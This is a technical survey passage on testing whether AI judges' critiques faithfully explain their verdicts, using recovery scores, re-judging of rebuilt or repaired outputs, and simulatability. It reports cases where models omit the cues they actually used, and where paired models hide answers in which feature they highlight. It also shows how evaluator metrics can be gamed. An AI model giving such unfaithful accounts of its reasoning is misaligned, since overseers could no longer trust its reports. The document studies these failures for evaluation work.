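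Some extra information is relevant, though. Suppose a judge fails any answer other than 2 h 35 min. Critique A says that the answer counts 25 minutes instead of 35. It contains verdict information because it shows that the answer is wrong. The figure of 25 is extra information, as are any remarks about layout, but it is the most useful part of the explanation.

A rubric partly solves this problem. The identity holds for anything that the prompt and output determine, so a tester can replace the overall verdict with a list of the decisions on each criterion. Information about which criterion the output failed then counts as verdict information, and the limit rises to $K$ bits for $K$ yes-or-no criteria.

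Many judges give different verdicts on different runs. For these judges, $I(V;C\mid X,Y)$ must be subtracted from the right-hand side to account for the information the critique carries about randomness in the verdict. For example, if a judge tossed a coin to decide whether to write "pass" or "fail", its critiques would carry 1 bit of information about the verdict and none about the output.

### Sixteen possible outputs

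A small example shows how much a critique's information about the output can differ from its information about the verdict. Suppose a prompt has 16 equally likely outputs, which differ in four independent yes-or-no features: whether the final figure is right, whether the answer shows its working, whether it uses the 24-hour clock and whether it is in full sentences. The judge passes an output if the final figure is right and ignores the other three features.

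| Features the critique reports | Outputs left | Chance of picking the true one | Verdict information | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 in 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Final figure | 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Working, clock, sentences | 2 | 1 in 2 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| All four | 1 | Certain | 1 bit | 3 bits |

The critique that reports only the final figure gives the entire basis for the verdict, but the reader can use it to pick the true output only 1 time in 8. A reader given the critique that reports the other three features would pick correctly 1 time in 2, but would still have to guess whether the output had passed.

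The example also shows a drawback of the control in which the tester tells the reader the verdict beforehand. This control measures only the information that the critique adds to the verdict. A reader who knows the verdict has already narrowed the possible outputs to eight. The critique about the final figure adds nothing and scores zero, while the one about the other three features raises the reader's chance of identifying the output from 1 in 8 to certainty. It therefore makes sense to report recovery both with and without the verdict.

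Another option is to measure directly how much information a critique carries about the verdict, as REV and RORA do for written rationales and the labels they support. This gives no credit for irrelevant detail, but it still can't show what caused the verdict. Suppose a judge checks only the final figure, which is right in 90% of the answers that show their working and 10% of those that don't, and that half of all answers show their working. A critique that reports only whether the working is there would carry 0.53 bits of information about the verdict, even though the judge ignores the working.

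### Information that a reader can use

So far we have assumed a reader who draws every possible inference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with this assumption using the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decipher them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

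Their alternative restricts attention to a family of predictors that the reader could actually use. They write the family as a script V, which is why the measure is usually called V-information. Since $V$ already stands for the verdict here, let $\mathcal F$ be the family:

$$I_{\mathcal F}(C\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\big[-\log f(y\mid\varnothing)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\big[-\log f(y\mid c)\big].$$

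The first term is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve without the critique, and the second is the same quantity with the critique. If the family contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version that discounts what other variables already reveal. For a critique, those variables would include the prompt.

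The distinction explains why the model that Parikh and colleagues trained wrote 12 when the description of the error implied 5.2. The description contained all the information needed to get 5.2, but the model couldn't use it.

Processing a text can also make its information more usable, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* points out that such processing creates no new information in Shannon's sense. So if a model recovers the output better from a paraphrase of a critique than from the critique itself, the paraphrasing model hasn't necessarily added information about the output. It may have spelled out an inference that the reader had missed.

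Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric, a difference that *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises. A reader like Gemini in the exam study may therefore match feedback to an answer easily and still be unable to recover the answer from the feedback.

A critique also doesn't have to be true to carry information in Shannon's sense. A judge that called every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right would convey a full bit to anyone who knew it did this. A reader who took its critiques at face value would do worse than with no critique at all. The pointwise version of usable information is negative in such cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would have predicted better without the input. A critique could have the same effect by accident,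 for example if the judge misread "25 minutes" as "15 minutes".

A recovery score therefore depends on both the critique and the reader, and the right reader depends on the purpose. If pupils will receive the feedback, a leading model's score may greatly overstate what they could work out from it. An auditor who wants to know whether the critique contains the information at all should use the strongest reader available.

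### Keeping only what the verdict depends on

Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum length of a description for a given amount of allowed error. That length depends on what counts as an error. In a recovery test, differences between the original output and the reconstruction count as errors. For an explanation of a verdict, we could instead count only changes in the verdict.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, took this approach with image classifiers. Applied to a judge, it works as follows. Let $S$ be the set of features that a critique names, and let $J(y)$ be the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Keep the features in $S$, replace all the others at random to get a new output $\tilde y$, and run the judge again. The distortion is

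$$D(S)=\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\big(J(y)-J(\tilde y)\big)^2\Big],$$

and the best explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit.

In the 16-output example, keeping the final figure and randomising everything else never changes the verdict, so a critique that names only the final figure has a distortion of 0. Randomising only the final figure changes the verdict half the time, so a critique that names the other three features has a distortion of 1/4, the same as one that names nothing. Naming all four features also gives a distortion of 0, but three of them are unnecessary. On this view, a good explanation leaves out whatever the verdict doesn't depend on, but a reader needs much of that information to reconstruct the output.

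The size of the set matters because a complete copy of the output also has no distortion. The choice of error measure matters just as much, because squared error on a reconstruction, for instance, gives little weight to a small detail even if the verdict depends on it.

Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set much closer to the minimum size than the full set. A tester with a critique has an easier task, because the critique already proposes a set. The tester can estimate that set's distortion just by making repeated edits and calling the judge, although this won't show whether a smaller set would have been enough.

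The harder practical problem is choosing replacements. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, warn that random replacements can produce inputs unlike the model's training data, so its response may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. They recommend filling the gaps with a generative model to keep the inputs realistic. In the trip answer, a random number in place of 25 would contradict the total, and a judge might fail the answer for that reason alone.

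Some distortion is probably unavoidable. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation much simpler than the model it describes must differ from that model on some inputs. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice against treating faithfulness as all or nothing.

### A recovery score for summaries

Researchers have used information gain to score summaries, where recovering the source is a more natural goal than it is for critiques. The idea goes back to the Shannon Game, which Hovy and Lin proposed in 1998. One person guesses a document letter by letter with the document in view, another with only a summary, and a third with no help. In a small trial, guessing without help sometimes took more than three hours.

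Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the people with GPT-2, a small early language model. Let $I(D)$ be the document's negative log probability and $I(D\mid S)$ the same quantity when the summary $S$ comes first in the prompt. The Shannon Score is

$$\frac{I(D)-I(D\mid S)}{I(D)-I(D\mid D)},$$

which compares the help from the summary with the help from the document itself.

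Their example is a news story about a whale's record migration. The story had an information content of 580 on its own, 482 given a good summary and 52 given the story itself, so the good summary scored $98/528$, or 0.19. A nonsensical summary, which claimed that a humpback had "told CNN mammals that Baja was a previous Pacific website", lowered the figure to 540 and scored 0.08. It was worthless as a summary but still reduced the figure 41% as much as the good one did, because it contained many of the story's words.

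For each of 100 news articles, the article's own summary scored higher than the same summary with its words scrambled and higher than a summary of another article. Across 17 summarisation systems, the unnormalised gain, $I(D)-I(D\mid S)$, also agreed better with experts' ratings of coherence and relevance than the established measures Egan and colleagues compared it with.

However, the gain correlated with summary length at 0.54, while the experts' relevance ratings correlated with length at only 0.21. The gain was also higher for summaries that copied long passages from the source. Both biases would be worse in a test of critiques. Some reward for coverage is reasonable for a summary, which is supposed to preserve the main content of its source, but a critique may need to mention only one error.

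### Mutual information between reviews

The best-known information measures for evaluative text compare one review with another. They grew out of peer prediction, a way of paying people for honest opinions that nobody can check. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed rewarding a reviewer according to how well the review helps a language model predict a second reviewer's comments on the same item, so a vague review earns little.

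Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this into a score called GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. If $r$ is the review under test and $r'$ is another review of the same paper, the score is

$$\text{GEM}=\log p(r'\mid r)-\log p(r').$$

A model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that similar phrasing doesn't count as shared information. A variant, GEM-S, adds a synopsis $z$, usually the paper's abstract, to both sides:

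$$\text{GEM-S}=\log p(r'\mid r,z)-\log p(r'\mid z).$$

Two reviews of the same paper will mention the same topic and method even if neither reviewer read past the abstract. Conditioning on the abstract removes most of the credit for this overlap, much as conditioning on the prompt does in a recovery test.

To test the scores, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR. Some edits removed information, and others only changed the style or added padding. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, for GEM, GEM-S and a GPT-4o examiner that graded reviews directly.

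| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete, then let a model fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Replace with a review based only on the abstract | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Add meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

The examiner was very sensitive to missing sentences, but it was easier to fool than GEM or GEM-S. It rated a made-up review, written by a model that had seen only the abstract, above the real one. GEM-S penalised the made-up review about three times as heavily as GEM did. On a separate set of student reviews, the examiner had the highest rank correlation with an instructor's grades, at 0.54, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM.

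Whether models or human reviewers score higher can depend on what the tester conditions on. Several large models outscored human reviewers on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. When the synopsis also included the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors, human reviewers scored highest. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest that the models had raised their scores by repeating the authors' statements.

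Neither version of GEM compares a review with the paper. Both rely on agreement between reviews, which is only an indirect sign of how much information the reviews carry about the paper. In an example from Robertson, two reviewers independently report some yes-or-no fact about a paper, and each is right 90% of the time. Each report carries 0.53 bits about the paper but only 0.32 bits about the other report. A sound criticism that only one reviewer noticed may get no credit. And if all the reviews come from the same model, as critiques from an AI judge might, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that the method may unfairly give that model the highest score.

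*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) proposed a simpler measure, TVD-MI, which doesn't need token probabilities. A model sees two responses and decides whether they have the same source. The score is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1. If the model recognises 90% of the pairs that share a source and rejects 80% of those that don't, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives 0. This is essentially a yes-or-no matching test, and a tester could adapt it by asking whether a critique is about a given output.

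On nine translation and summarisation datasets, TVD-MI was fairly good at distinguishing pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one deliberately distorted or lazy response. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.70 to 0.77. On ICLR peer reviews, the only evaluative text in the study, it was 0.54, barely better than chance. This gives little reason to expect the method to catch a poor critique of a long, complex output.

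*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later tested measures of this type on seven datasets. AI judges again agreed best with human ratings but were open to manipulation. The measure that performed best overall splits the reference text into statements and uses a model to check whether the response supports each one. It then subtracts the response's support for statements taken from an unrelated text. For critiques, the equivalent would be to split the judged output into statements and check which ones the critique supports, which is close to feature recovery.

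The argument for these measures depends on the data processing inequality, the theorem that rewriting a text without looking at its source again can't add information about that source. The inequality doesn't always hold for estimates. Xu, Lu and colleagues show that if the estimation error is at most $\varepsilon$, manipulation can still raise the average score by up to $2\varepsilon$.

The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who goes back to the source for more material. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a response could raise its score by including as much detail from the source as possible, whether or not the detail is useful. An AI judge could do this because it always has access to the output. Even a perfect estimate of mutual information would give the highest score to a critique that, like critique C, copies the whole output.

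## Re-judging rebuilt and edited outputs to test sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A recovery score, which measures how closely a reconstruction resembles the original output, rewards detail whether or not the detail affected the verdict. A tester can avoid this by giving the reconstruction to the same judge and checking whether the verdict stays the same. The tester can also take the original output, repair only the faults that the critique mentions, and check whether the verdict changes. Both checks come from research on a simpler kind of explanation, in which a model highlights the words that supposedly led to its prediction.

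### The two measures for highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the measures their standard form. Let $m(t)_j$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class $j$ after reading a text $t$, and let $r$ be the highlighted passage. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(t)_j-m(t\setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(t)_j-m(r)_j,$$

where $t\setminus r$ is the text without the passage.

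Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a film review is negative, and it highlights "dull and far too long" as evidence. If its confidence falls to 30% without those words, their comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 85% sure given only those words, their sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation scores high on the first measure and low on the second. Since a low sufficiency score means the words are nearly sufficient, "sufficiency gap" is a clearer name.

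Neither score means much without a baseline, because typical values vary from task to task. On texts that averaged 16 tokens, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.44 for words ranked by LIME, a popular method of estimating each word's influence, and 0.08 for words ranked at random. On film reviews that averaged 774 tokens, the score for LIME was lower, at 0.19, but still about three times the 0.06 for random words.

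### Applying the measures to a critique

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extended sufficiency and comprehensiveness to natural-language explanations for models that handle images and text. An AI judge's critique isn't part of the output, so a tester can't delete it from the output or show it to the judge as if it were an answer. The natural substitutes are to rebuild the output from the critique, which tests sufficiency, and to repair the original output, which tests comprehensiveness.

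Let $J(y)$ be the probability that the judge gives a text $y$ the original verdict, which for the trip answer was a fail. The tester can estimate it by running the judge many times. Let $\hat y$ be an output that a reader rebuilds from the prompt and the critique, and let $y'$ be the original with only the named faults repaired. Then

$$\text{sufficiency gap}=J(y)-\mathbb E\big[J(\hat y)\big],$$

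$$\text{comprehensiveness}=J(y)-J(y').$$

Nobody appears to have published this procedure for AI judges' critiques, so the numbers below are invented. The judge fails the original trip answer 92% of the time. A reader uses critique A, which points out that 25 minutes should be 35, to rebuild an answer with the same wrong step and total. The judge fails this version 88% of the time, so the sufficiency gap is 0.04. An editor changes 25 to 35 in the original and corrects the total to 2 h 35 min. The judge fails the repaired answer 15% of the time, so the comprehensiveness is 0.77.

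With 100 runs on each text, a difference of 0.04 is about the size of the standard error and could easily be chance, but a difference of 0.77 could not. The tester should also use the same judging prompt throughout, including the request for a critique. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision, and argues that tests based on altering the input don't suit models' explanations of themselves.

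The test replaces ERASER's deletion with a repair because deleting a fault can introduce another. Deleting "25 minutes" would leave the second sentence of the trip answer as "From 16:10 to 16:45 is", which would give the judge another reason to fail it. If the verdict were a pass, the tester would instead spoil the merit that the critique mentions.

### Why the rebuilt output is the weaker test

Critique A does well on both measures, but other critiques can have an equally small sufficiency gap. Critique B calls the answer "clear but inaccurate", and critique C quotes the whole answer and adds "This is too brief." The table uses more invented numbers. The first judge checks only whether the answer is right, and the second fails any answer under thirty words. Both fail the original 92% of the time.

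| What the judge checks | Critique | Fails rebuilt output | Sufficiency gap | Fails repaired output | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct duration | A | 88% | 0.04 | 15% | 0.77 |
| Correct duration | B | 90% | 0.02 | No specific repair | Undefined |
| Correct duration | C | 92% | 0.00 | 93%, after lengthening | −0.01 |
| Length | A | 92% | 0.00 | 92% | 0.00 |

A reader of critique B knows the answer was wrong and writes a different wrong answer, which the judge also fails. A reader of critique C copies the original. In the last row, critique A has nothing to do with the judge's real reason, but the reader writes a short answer anyway because short answers suit the task, so the hidden cue reappears in the rebuilt output even though the critique never mentioned it. Every sufficiency gap in the table is small, and only the repairs show that the critiques in the last two rows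 are unfaithful.

A suitable baseline exposes part of the problem. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) normalises its scores against the classifier's response to a text with every word masked. This works poorly for a failed answer, since a judge will presumably fail a blank page too. A better baseline is the control from a recovery test, in which the reader rebuilds the output from the prompt alone. If the reader then writes a correct answer that the first judge fails 6% of the time, critique A has closed $(0.88-0.06)/(0.92-0.06)$, or 95%, of the difference in failure rates.

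By that calculation, however, critique B has closed 98%, so the tester also needs the control in which the reader sees only the prompt and the verdict. If the judge fails about 90% of the resulting answers, the test gives no evidence that either critique contributed anything beyond the verdict. Reproducing a more detailed verdict, such as a pattern of passes and fails on ten criteria, would be a harder test.

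Planting the fault in a good answer should work better than rebuilding the whole output. The tester writes a correct forty-word answer, changes only 35 to 25 and the total to match, and runs each judge on the result. The first judge should fail it and the second should pass it. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) scores sufficiency similarly for models that make recommendations or decide whether a request needs review. It keeps one feature that the model cited, removes the other changeable information, and counts how often the decision stays the same.

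Even a faithful critique may not bring the gap to zero. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, 2026) derives upper limits on the sufficiency that any method of selecting parts of the input can achieve on a given task. On most of the language, protein and molecule datasets tested, no method could achieve full sufficiency. Because the limit depends on the task, a gap of 0.04 might be the best possible on one task and mediocre on another.

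### Selections that give away the answer

The leak in critique B is obvious because "inaccurate" practically states the verdict. The choice of which words to highlight can leak a prediction less visibly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined a system in which one model picks a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit and a second model guesses the digit from that pixel. The second model was right 96% of the time. One pixel can't normally identify a digit, but the two models had trained together and developed a code in which the first model recognised the digit and indicated it by the pixel's position.

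Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a medical example. A method highlights a patient's height whenever the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour whenever it points to a cold. Neither fact helps a doctor tell the two illnesses apart, yet anyone who knows the pattern can read off the diagnosis. In the notation used here, let $y_S$ be the contents of the highlighted features $S$, and let $E_S=1$ mean that the method chose to highlight them. The explanation encodes the verdict $v$ if

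$$p(v\mid y_S,E_S=1)\neq p(v\mid y_S).$$

In other words, the fact that the method chose these features reveals something about the verdict that their contents don't.

Encoding can also be unintentional. Puli and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and select all the words it had based its answer on. One review read, "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." The model selected only "hollow". When the researchers replaced "That is it" with an instruction to swap the adjectives, the model selected only "resplendent". It had clearly used the ending to decide which adjective described the film, but it left the ending out of its explanation on more than 70% of the reviews.

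Such an explanation would probably do well on both ERASER measures, because "hollow" alone suggests a bad review and the rest of the text doesn't. Puli and colleagues prove that such an explanation can also get the best possible result on two established scores that measure how much predictive information remains after the explanation is removed. To find the omission, a tester would have to edit the ending, which the explanation leaves out.

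A critique could have the same gap. Suppose the judge's rubric allows an error of up to ten minutes if the answer says "about". The trip answer is off by exactly ten minutes and doesn't say "about". Changing 25 to 35 and correcting the total would turn the fail into a pass, but so would adding "about" to the original. Critique A therefore passes the repair test but leaves out part of the reason for the verdict, so it is useful to also edit some features that the critique doesn't mention. *Necessary or Sufficient?* includes such a check, which tests whether any uncited feature matters more than the least important cited one.

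Jethani and colleagues addressed deliberate codes by training a separate evaluator on random selections of features, so that it could not learn what a particular selection meant. For critiques, the nearest equivalent is a reader not trained on that judge's critiques. This won't help if the critique states the verdict in plain English. Puli and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their definitions to free-text explanations.

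### Unusual texts and untidy repairs

When a text is cut up, the model may respond to the damage instead of the missing information, a drawback Kolek and colleagues also noted for random replacements. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much this can distort the scores. It added a procedure that detects whether the input is a whole text, a highlighted passage or the remainder, and adjusts the prediction accordingly. On a set of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of one kind of explanation from 0.13 to 0.61 while the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 58.2.

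That was a deliberate trick, but high scores can also accompany explanations that are useless to people. Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used a method that searches directly for fragments with high sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Its fragments scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random ones (higher is better for both). A legal expert read the fragments from ten cases and found that in seven, they neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to decide whether there was one. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based".

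By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the expert's opinion concerns plausibility, so it doesn't prove that the fragments were unfaithful. The classifier may have relied on them, or the search may have found fragments that had a strong effect only when the rest of the text was missing. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

Rebuilding or repairing a whole answer avoids broken sentences. But a rebuilt answer tends to have the reader's style, which the judge may like or dislike, so it makes sense to also have the reader rewrite the original output while looking at it, and then judge that version. If the verdict differs from the one on the original, style is affecting it.

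Repairs can be hard to interpret because fixing one error often means changing something else. In the trip answer, correcting the 25 minutes also requires correcting the total, so even a judge that looks only at the last line would change its verdict. The tester can separate the two effects by making each change alone. Suppose the judge fails the answer 90% of the time when only the step is right and 20% of the time when only the total is right. The verdict then depended mostly on the total, and the error diagnosed in critique A had little effect on it. This check is imperfect because both mixed versions contradict themselves, and the judge could fail them for that reason.

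Asking a model to make the repair adds a further risk. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested models on editing an input to change their own prediction. There was a trade-off between changing the prediction and keeping the edit small, and left to themselves the models made edits that changed the prediction trivially. An editing model that rewrites the whole trip answer will probably get it a pass, but that pass is little evidence about the fault the critique mentioned. The tester should restrict the editor to that fault and compare the result with an irrelevant edit of the same size. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses a similar control for clinical-trial predictions, comparing the passages a model cites with the same number of random passages of matching length.

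Some critiques give an editor nothing to repair because they cite text that isn't there. In *SAE-Audit*, between 16% and 19% of the quotations that two language models gave as evidence did not appear in the trial documents. A critique from the judge that misread 25 as 15 would also leave nothing to repair, so the test couldn't confirm that the critique was faithful.

### When each of two faults is enough

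Low comprehensiveness can also mislead even when the edit is sound. DeYoung and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the highlighted words had little influence. But suppose a judge fails any answer that is wrong or under thirty words, and the trip answer is both. Critique A correctly gives one of the judge's reasons, but the repaired answer is still too short and fails again, so the critique's comprehensiveness is about zero.

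Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. A language model explains that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be denied again because of the home.

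The study used seven simplified rule systems, covering computer access and eligibility for benefits. Each was small enough for a program to check every combination of facts, so the program served as an exact oracle for whether changing the facts in an explanation could win approval. Define a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees the denial by itself, once the thing requested is fixed. If $\Delta$ is the set of cited facts that the applicant may change, then changing them can win approval exactly when

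$$\Delta\cap R\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every reason }R.$$

The explanation must include at least one fact from every reason. In the housing case, the two reasons are the assets and the home, so citing only one leaves the other in place. If two reasons shared a fact, changing that fact could remove both.

Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. On denials with a single reason, whether an explanation cited a true reason predicted well whether acting on it could work. For the smaller open models, the area under the curve was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. On denials with several reasons, it was 0.49. Among 17,859 explanations of such denials that cited at least one true reason in full, 37% could not have led to approval. In one rule system, the reasons shared a fact, and citing a true reason did help to predict success, with an area of 0.78, as the formula predicts.

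More capable models gave more complete explanations. The five frontier models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons, while the smaller open models did so in 23% to 70%. When a denial had four or more reasons, the frontier average fell to 84%. Telling the models to list every rule responsible raised the rate for all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

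These models were explaining decisions by a separate rule system whose rules they could read, so the study doesn't measure how faithfully an AI judge explains itself. There is also no oracle for an AI judge. Still, the same logic applies. If repairing the named fault changes the verdict, the fault made a difference. If the verdict stays the same, the fault may have been irrelevant or another fault may have been enough, so the tester has to repair other faults too, alone and in combination. The tester can also plant the named fault in an otherwise good answer. If the judge fails that answer, the fault could have caused the original fail.

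### How judges respond to real edits

The closest experiment on AI judges edited the critique instead of the output. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) had three open models evaluate summaries and stories. Each model first listed the errors it found, giving the passage, an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5 for each, and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers changed the list, left the summary or story unchanged, and had the model generate the score again.

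Raising every severity by one point changed the score in only 13% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The models responded more to wording. When the researchers raised the severities by two points and also rewrote the explanations to sound worse, 26% to 79% of the scores changed. When they added a maximum-severity error that covered the whole text and supposedly ruined it, 19% to 71% of the scores changed.

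Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the explanations have limited faithfulness. The results suggest that the models don't simply calculate the score from the list. But the models could still read the text, so one that ignored a made-up fatal error may have been right to do so. Score changes in the wrong direction are harder to justify. Deleting errors from the list lowered the score, usually in about 1% to 3% of cases but in up to 18% for some combinations of model and criterion.

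This experiment tests whether the written critique influenced the score, not whether the faults it names did. A judge could notice the 25 minutes, decide to fail the answer and then write critique A. In that case, editing the critique would not change the verdict, but repairing the output would.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) edited the output in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and one rubric criterion for each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response that was supposed to meet the criterion and one that was supposed to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged both. The verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs. When the researchers instead kept the response the same and reversed the criterion, the verdict flipped for 16.8% of responses by one model and 32.2% of those by another.

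Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some of these failures may be due to the writer, Mistral-7B, which won't always have written a response that clearly met or violated the criterion. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges now in use. The study didn't examine critiques, but it shows why a tester shouldn't trust one without editing the output. If a judge fails both responses in a pair, a critique that attributes the second response's failure to missing the criterion is suspect, because the judge also failed a response that was meant to satisfy it.

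### Why a reader can't do the repair

Re-judging can test the sufficiency half of the recovery idea. A reader produces an output from the critique, and the judge evaluates it. The verdict shows whether the information in the critique, together with whatever the reader filled in, is enough to get the same result. This is also a fairer test than similarity, because the reader isn't penalized for getting the layout and wording wrong.

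To test comprehensiveness, the tester has to edit the original output, removing the faults the critique names and keeping everything else the same. The critique leaves out most of what has to stay the same, so a reader who has only critique A could write a corrected answer, but it might differ from the original in many other ways. Suppose the judge that fails short answers wrote critique A, and the reader's corrected version explains each step and runs to forty words. The judge would pass it, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the arithmetic had caused the original fail. If an editor changed only the two figures in the original, the judge would fail it again.

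## Predicting the judge from its critique

A tester can also show the reader the output and hide the verdict. An explanation has high simulatability if it helps a reader predict the decisions of the model it explains. For an AI judge, those decisions are which outputs pass and which fail. To predict them, the reader has to infer the judge's rule, whereas in a recovery test the output is hidden and the reader has to infer the judge's input. A critique that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

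### Forward and counterfactual prediction

In the forward form of the test, the reader sees the prompt $x$, the output $y$ and the critique $c$, and predicts the judge's verdict $v$. In the counterfactual form, the reader also sees $v$, and predicts the same judge's verdict on a changed output $y'$.

Suppose the tester writes two new versions of the trip answer, which gave 2 h 25 min instead of 2 h 35 min. The corrected version gives the right duration but is still under thirty words long. The longer version keeps the mistake and is forty words long. A judge that checks only the duration will pass the corrected version and fail the longer one, while a judge that checks only the length will do the opposite.

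Critique A points to the faulty step, and critique B calls the answer "clear but inaccurate". Readers of either will expect the corrected version to pass and the longer one to fail. Critique C quotes the whole answer and adds "This is too brief", so its readers will expect the reverse.

| Critique | Recovers the wrong figures? | Predicts the original fail? | Correct predictions about new versions, duration judge | Correct predictions about new versions, length judge |
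|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| A | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| B | No | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Critique B is the worst of the three for recovering the judged output, but it predicts the duration judge as well as critique A does. Critique C predicts that judge worst, even though it is the best for recovery. If the length judge wrote critique C, only its last four words help predict the length judge, and the quotation that makes recovery so easy does not.

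In the row without a critique, a reader who checks the arithmetic will already expect any sensible judge to pass right answers and fail wrong ones. Critiques A and B therefore don't improve predictions about the duration judge, even if they are faithful. This makes a lack of improvement weak evidence against a critique when the judge behaves as expected, and the test is more useful for judges with surprising rules.

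The new versions also have to distinguish between the rules a judge might be using. If the tester corrected and lengthened the answer in the same version, both judges would pass it, and readers of critiques A and C would both predict a pass.

### When the critique gives away the verdict

Forward prediction has a flaw called leakage. If a critique contains the words "this fails", a reader can predict the verdict perfectly without learning the reasons for it. Most explanations leak to some extent. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that human-written explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

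Researchers proposed three corrections between 2020 and 2024 and tested them with versions of T5, a family of small language models. These models are long outdated, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the ways the corrections can fail are still relevant to critiques.

The first correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), works as follows when applied to a judge:

1. A reader model predicts each verdict three times, from the output alone, from the critique alone, and from both.
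2. The tester counts a critique as leaking if the reader gets the verdict right from the critique alone.
3. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group, the tester calculates how much the critique improves on the output alone.
4. The tester averages the two groups' results, giving each group equal weight.

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the reader predicts verdict $i$ correctly from the output and critique, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the output alone. If group $G_1$ holds the $n_1$ leaking critiques and $G_0$ the $n_0$ others, then

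$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in G_k}(a_i-b_i),\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1).$$

Suppose 90 of 100 critiques leak, and the reader correctly predicts 70% of verdicts in each group from the output alone. With the critiques, accuracy rises to 100% in the leaking group and 80% in the other. The overall improvement is 28 points, but LAS is 20 points because it weights the two groups equally.

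Adjusting for leakage can reverse the conclusion. On the sentence task, one system's explanations let the reader predict 93.7% of its answers, yet their LAS was −15.8 points. The explanations that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the reader. Hase and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

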